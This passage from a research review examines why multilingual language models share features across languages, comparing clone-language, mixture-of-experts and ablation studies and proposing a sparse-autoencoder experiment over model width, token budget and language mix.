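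Matching models by loss can also be impossible, because some models never reach the reference loss. Longpre and colleagues' transfer score measures how many tokens a bilingual model needs to predict a language as well as a model trained on that language alone. The score is undefined if the bilingual model never reaches that loss, so von Rad and colleagues instead compared losses after equal amounts of text in the target language.

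### Why do two experiments with balanced clones disagree?

Cloned languages should be the easiest case for any explanation, but the two main experiments with balanced clones seem to contradict each other. The clones aligned strongly in Dufter and Schütze's small BERT, but their embeddings remained almost unrelated in Schäfer and colleagues' model.

| | Dufter and Schütze | Schäfer and colleagues |
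|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fill in hidden words from both sides | Predict the next token |
| Shared besides the layers | Position embeddings, special tokens, random words from either clone | Presumably position embeddings |
| Parallel text | Every sentence appears in both clones | Each passage appears in one clone |
| Repetition | 100 passes over 228,000 words | One pass over 1.2 billion tokens |
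| Width | 64 | 768 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the studies' different measures. Dufter and Schütze checked whether the nearest vector was the right one, while Schäfer and colleagues averaged cosine similarities. Schäfer and colleagues' balanced model had fairly similar activations in its middle layers, so it might have done well on a nearest-vector test there. But the input embeddings can be compared more directly. Dufter and Schütze matched 88% of words at that level, whereas Schäfer and colleagues found that corresponding embeddings were hardly more similar than random pairs.

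Width probably isn't the reason, because Dufter and Schütze's large model was also 768 wide and still matched 63% of words at the input. Special tokens and random words seem to matter little, since removing either lowered the overall score only from 0.70 to 0.66 or 0.68. Repetition alone isn't enough. When the clones had different halves of the text, the small model made about 200 passes over it but matched only 28% of words at the input.

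That drop makes parallel text the most likely explanation. With separate position embeddings as well, the overall score fell to 0.07, close to the failure that Schäfer and colleagues observed. Dufter and Schütze's setup can therefore produce either result without changing the objective. But they didn't test next-token prediction, so the objective could still contribute.

One change to Schäfer and colleagues' experiment would test whether parallel text explains the disagreement. The original gives each of the two clones 600 million tokens, taken from different passages. The new version would give both clones the same 600 million tokens, at unrelated points in training. Each clone would still see as much text as before, and only once. If the embeddings of corresponding words became similar, parallel text would explain most of the disagreement. If they stayed unrelated, the next step would be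 to train Dufter and Schütze's small model to predict the next token. The new version would take little compute, since the original model trains in about six hours on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

### Studies that already vary more than one factor

Schäfer and colleagues come closest to testing several explanations at once. They varied model size, the amount of text and the balance between the languages. At their standard size and amount of text, an even split gave the better average result. But with more text (4.8 billion tokens) or a larger model (303 million parameters), the model trained on a 90/10 split predicted both clones better than the balanced model did. A dominant language may therefore help larger models more, at least with clones. However, they measured performance across these settings but compared internal representations only at the standard size.

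*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* examined features in models of two sizes and with four language mixtures, but the two sizes were trained on different kinds of text. Longpre and colleagues varied the number of parameters, the text and the number of languages across hundreds of runs, but measured only loss.

Von Rad and colleagues varied the tokenizer and the language pair in 39 models of one size, and their results complicate the generalization explanation. A fairer vocabulary made translated sentences much more similar in the first half of the network. For English and German, the first layer at which at least 90% of sentences matched their translations moved from layer 13 to layer 11. The languages also shared more of the neurons that support particular facts. But adding English text improved predictions in the other language no more than it did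 with the less fair vocabulary.

So more sharing doesn't necessarily lead to better predictions. But pooling examples across languages probably couldn't have helped much here, because the model had already seen 11 billion tokens in each language by the time of the comparison. Under the generalization explanation, sharing should help mainly with languages or concepts that have few examples, and this experiment didn't test those separately.

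### Spare experts

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to test the capacity explanation, because they have spare parameters. If languages share features only because capacity is scarce, the router (the component that chooses a few experts for each token) could send each language to its own experts.

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the experts that four models used for English sentences and their translations. This selection of experts, called routing, was generally most alike in the middle layers. The closer a language's routing was to English in those layers, the better the model understood that language. Routing for Bambara, which the models barely understood, remained different from English in all layers.

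*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found the same layer pattern in one of these models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and tested it by switching off the experts that a language used almost exclusively. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems in the affected language.

| Experts switched off | Bengali | Swahili | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 54.8% | 88.8% |
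| Early layers | 53.6% | 6.8% | 85.6% |
| Middle layers | 84.0% | 48.0% | 90.0% |
| Late layers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 90.4% |

The effect in the middle layers was small partly because there were few exclusive experts there to switch off. But their scarcity itself counts against the simple capacity explanation.

The evidence from mixture-of-experts models isn't conclusive, partly because one expert can still hold separate features for two languages. Developers also often penalize these models for using experts unevenly. An expert reserved for Swahili would go unused most of the time, so the penalty may discourage such experts regardless of the model's capacity. But the penalty doesn't obviously explain why experts exclusive to one language are rarer in the middle layers.

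The results for rare languages also fit poorly with the generalization explanation. Swahili and Bengali should gain the most from sharing, but Chen and colleagues found that they relied more on exclusive experts than languages such as German and French did. A likely reason is that the model had too little text in these languages to learn how they correspond to the others, which may make sharing hardest to start for the languages that need it most.

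In both studies, related languages also tended to use the same experts. Bandarkar and colleagues found nearly the same pattern when they measured distance from Chinese or French instead of English, though the trends were slightly weaker. We would expect this result if English were a hub, but also if all the languages clustered around a common center.

Sharing experts seems useful once a model has learned its languages. When Bandarkar and colleagues pushed the router towards middle-layer experts that were important for a task in English, performance in other languages rose by 1 to 2%. Interventions in other layers only made performance worse. This shows that models could benefit from sharing more, but it doesn't explain why they came to share.

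### A feasible experiment

A better test would vary size, text and language balance together and measure features as well as performance. The models could be 12 layers deep and 384, 768 or 1,536 wide. Each would train on either 2.4 or 9.6 billion tokens, in a single pass. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so some models of different sizes would have the same number of tokens per parameter:

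| Width | Parameters in the layers | Tokens per parameter, 2.4 billion tokens | Tokens per parameter, 9.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 21 million | 113 | 452 |
| 768 | 85 million | 28 | 113 |
| 1,536 | 340 million | 7 | 28 |

Using English, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese would allow comparisons of related and unrelated languages. In the balanced mixture, each would supply a quarter of the text. In the 90/10 mixture, English would supply 90% and the others would split the rest equally, giving each 80 million tokens at the smaller budget and 320 million at the larger one. With three random seeds for every combination, there would be 36 runs. Three more runs, at the middle width and the larger budget, would make Chinese dominant instead of English.

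All the models should use the same tokenizer, with a fair vocabulary, because the tokenizer strongly affected alignment in von Rad and colleagues' models. The researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each width, so that a poor choice for one size doesn't look like an effect of capacity. They should also filter out bilingual documents, which would otherwise become more or less common as the mixture changed.

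If computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the 39 runs would take about 2,500 hours on an RTX 3090, or two weeks on eight of them. That is about 4% of the computation in von Rad and colleagues' study. The models might still not be crowded enough to test scarcity properly. One extra run could train the smallest model on 50 billion tokens, matching EuroLLM-1.7B's ratio of tokens to parameters, for about 5% more computation.

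At each of three depths in every model, the researchers would train two sparse autoencoders, one with 8,192 dictionary entries and one with 32,768, both with 64 features active per token. They would train them on equal amounts of text in the four languages. A difference between models would count only if it appeared with both dictionary sizes. The overlap score would compare translated passages with unrelated ones, first on all passages and then only on those the model predicts well in both languages.

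The experiment also needs a causal test, and von Rad and colleagues have a suitable one. For a fact that the model knows in two languages, they find the neurons that matter most in each language. They switch off one language's neurons and measure how much less probable the right answer becomes in the other language. Their score is

(d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own)

Here d_own is the drop in the answer's log-probability from switching off the tested language's own neurons, and d_cross is the drop from switching off the other language's. The b terms are the drops from switching off neurons for a different fact, and subtracting them removes the effect of general damage. If the drops are 2.0 and 1.1 and both baselines are 0.5, the score is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The same test would work with features in place of neurons. Models this small store few facts, so sentences with a predictable last word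 would probably be better test material than facts.

### What the results would mean

If scarcity drives sharing, the number of tokens per parameter should matter more than model size. Sharing would be highest in the narrowest models trained on the most text and lowest in the widest models trained on the least. The 384-wide models trained on 2.4 billion tokens would share about as much as the 768-wide models trained on 9.6 billion, because both have 113 tokens per parameter.

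The generalization explanation would gain support if wider models shared more features across languages both on the same text and at matched loss, even in balanced mixtures. If that explanation is right, Spanish and Portuguese should share the most, and languages should share rare concepts more often than common ones that match equally well. If wider models shared more on the same text but not at matched loss, competence would be the more likely explanation.

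The dominant-language explanation would gain support if Spanish shared more features with English than with Portuguese when English dominates the mixture, and more with Chinese than with Portuguese when Chinese dominates. Higher sharing in the 90/10 mixture would not be enough, because generalization predicts it too. If sharing rose with width only in the 90/10 mixture, that would also suggest that larger models need a dominant language to share more.

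More than one cause could be at work, in which case sharing might fall between the first two widths, as scarcity eases, then rise at the third, as the model gets better at finding correspondences. Token efficiency fell and then rose in this way across the three sizes of Schäfer and colleagues' unbalanced clone models.

Causes can also strengthen one another. Suppose the overlap score rises from 0.20 in the narrowest model to 0.22 in the widest when the training data is balanced, but from 0.25 to 0.40 when the mixture is 90/10. If the effects of width and dominance only added up, the widest 90/10 model would score 0.27. The extra 0.13 would mean that a dominant language raises overlap much more in wide models than in narrow ones.

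Three seeds are enough to detect this effect only if scores vary little between runs. If scores from different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.05, the 0.13 effect has a standard error of about 0.06, because it combines the averages of four sets of runs, and would be only just detectable. Dufter and Schütze's results varied far more when little connected the languages, with standard deviations of up to 0.31 on individual tests, compared with 0.03 or less in their standard model. Balanced mixtures without bilingual documents may be just as unstable, so those runs should get extra seeds first.
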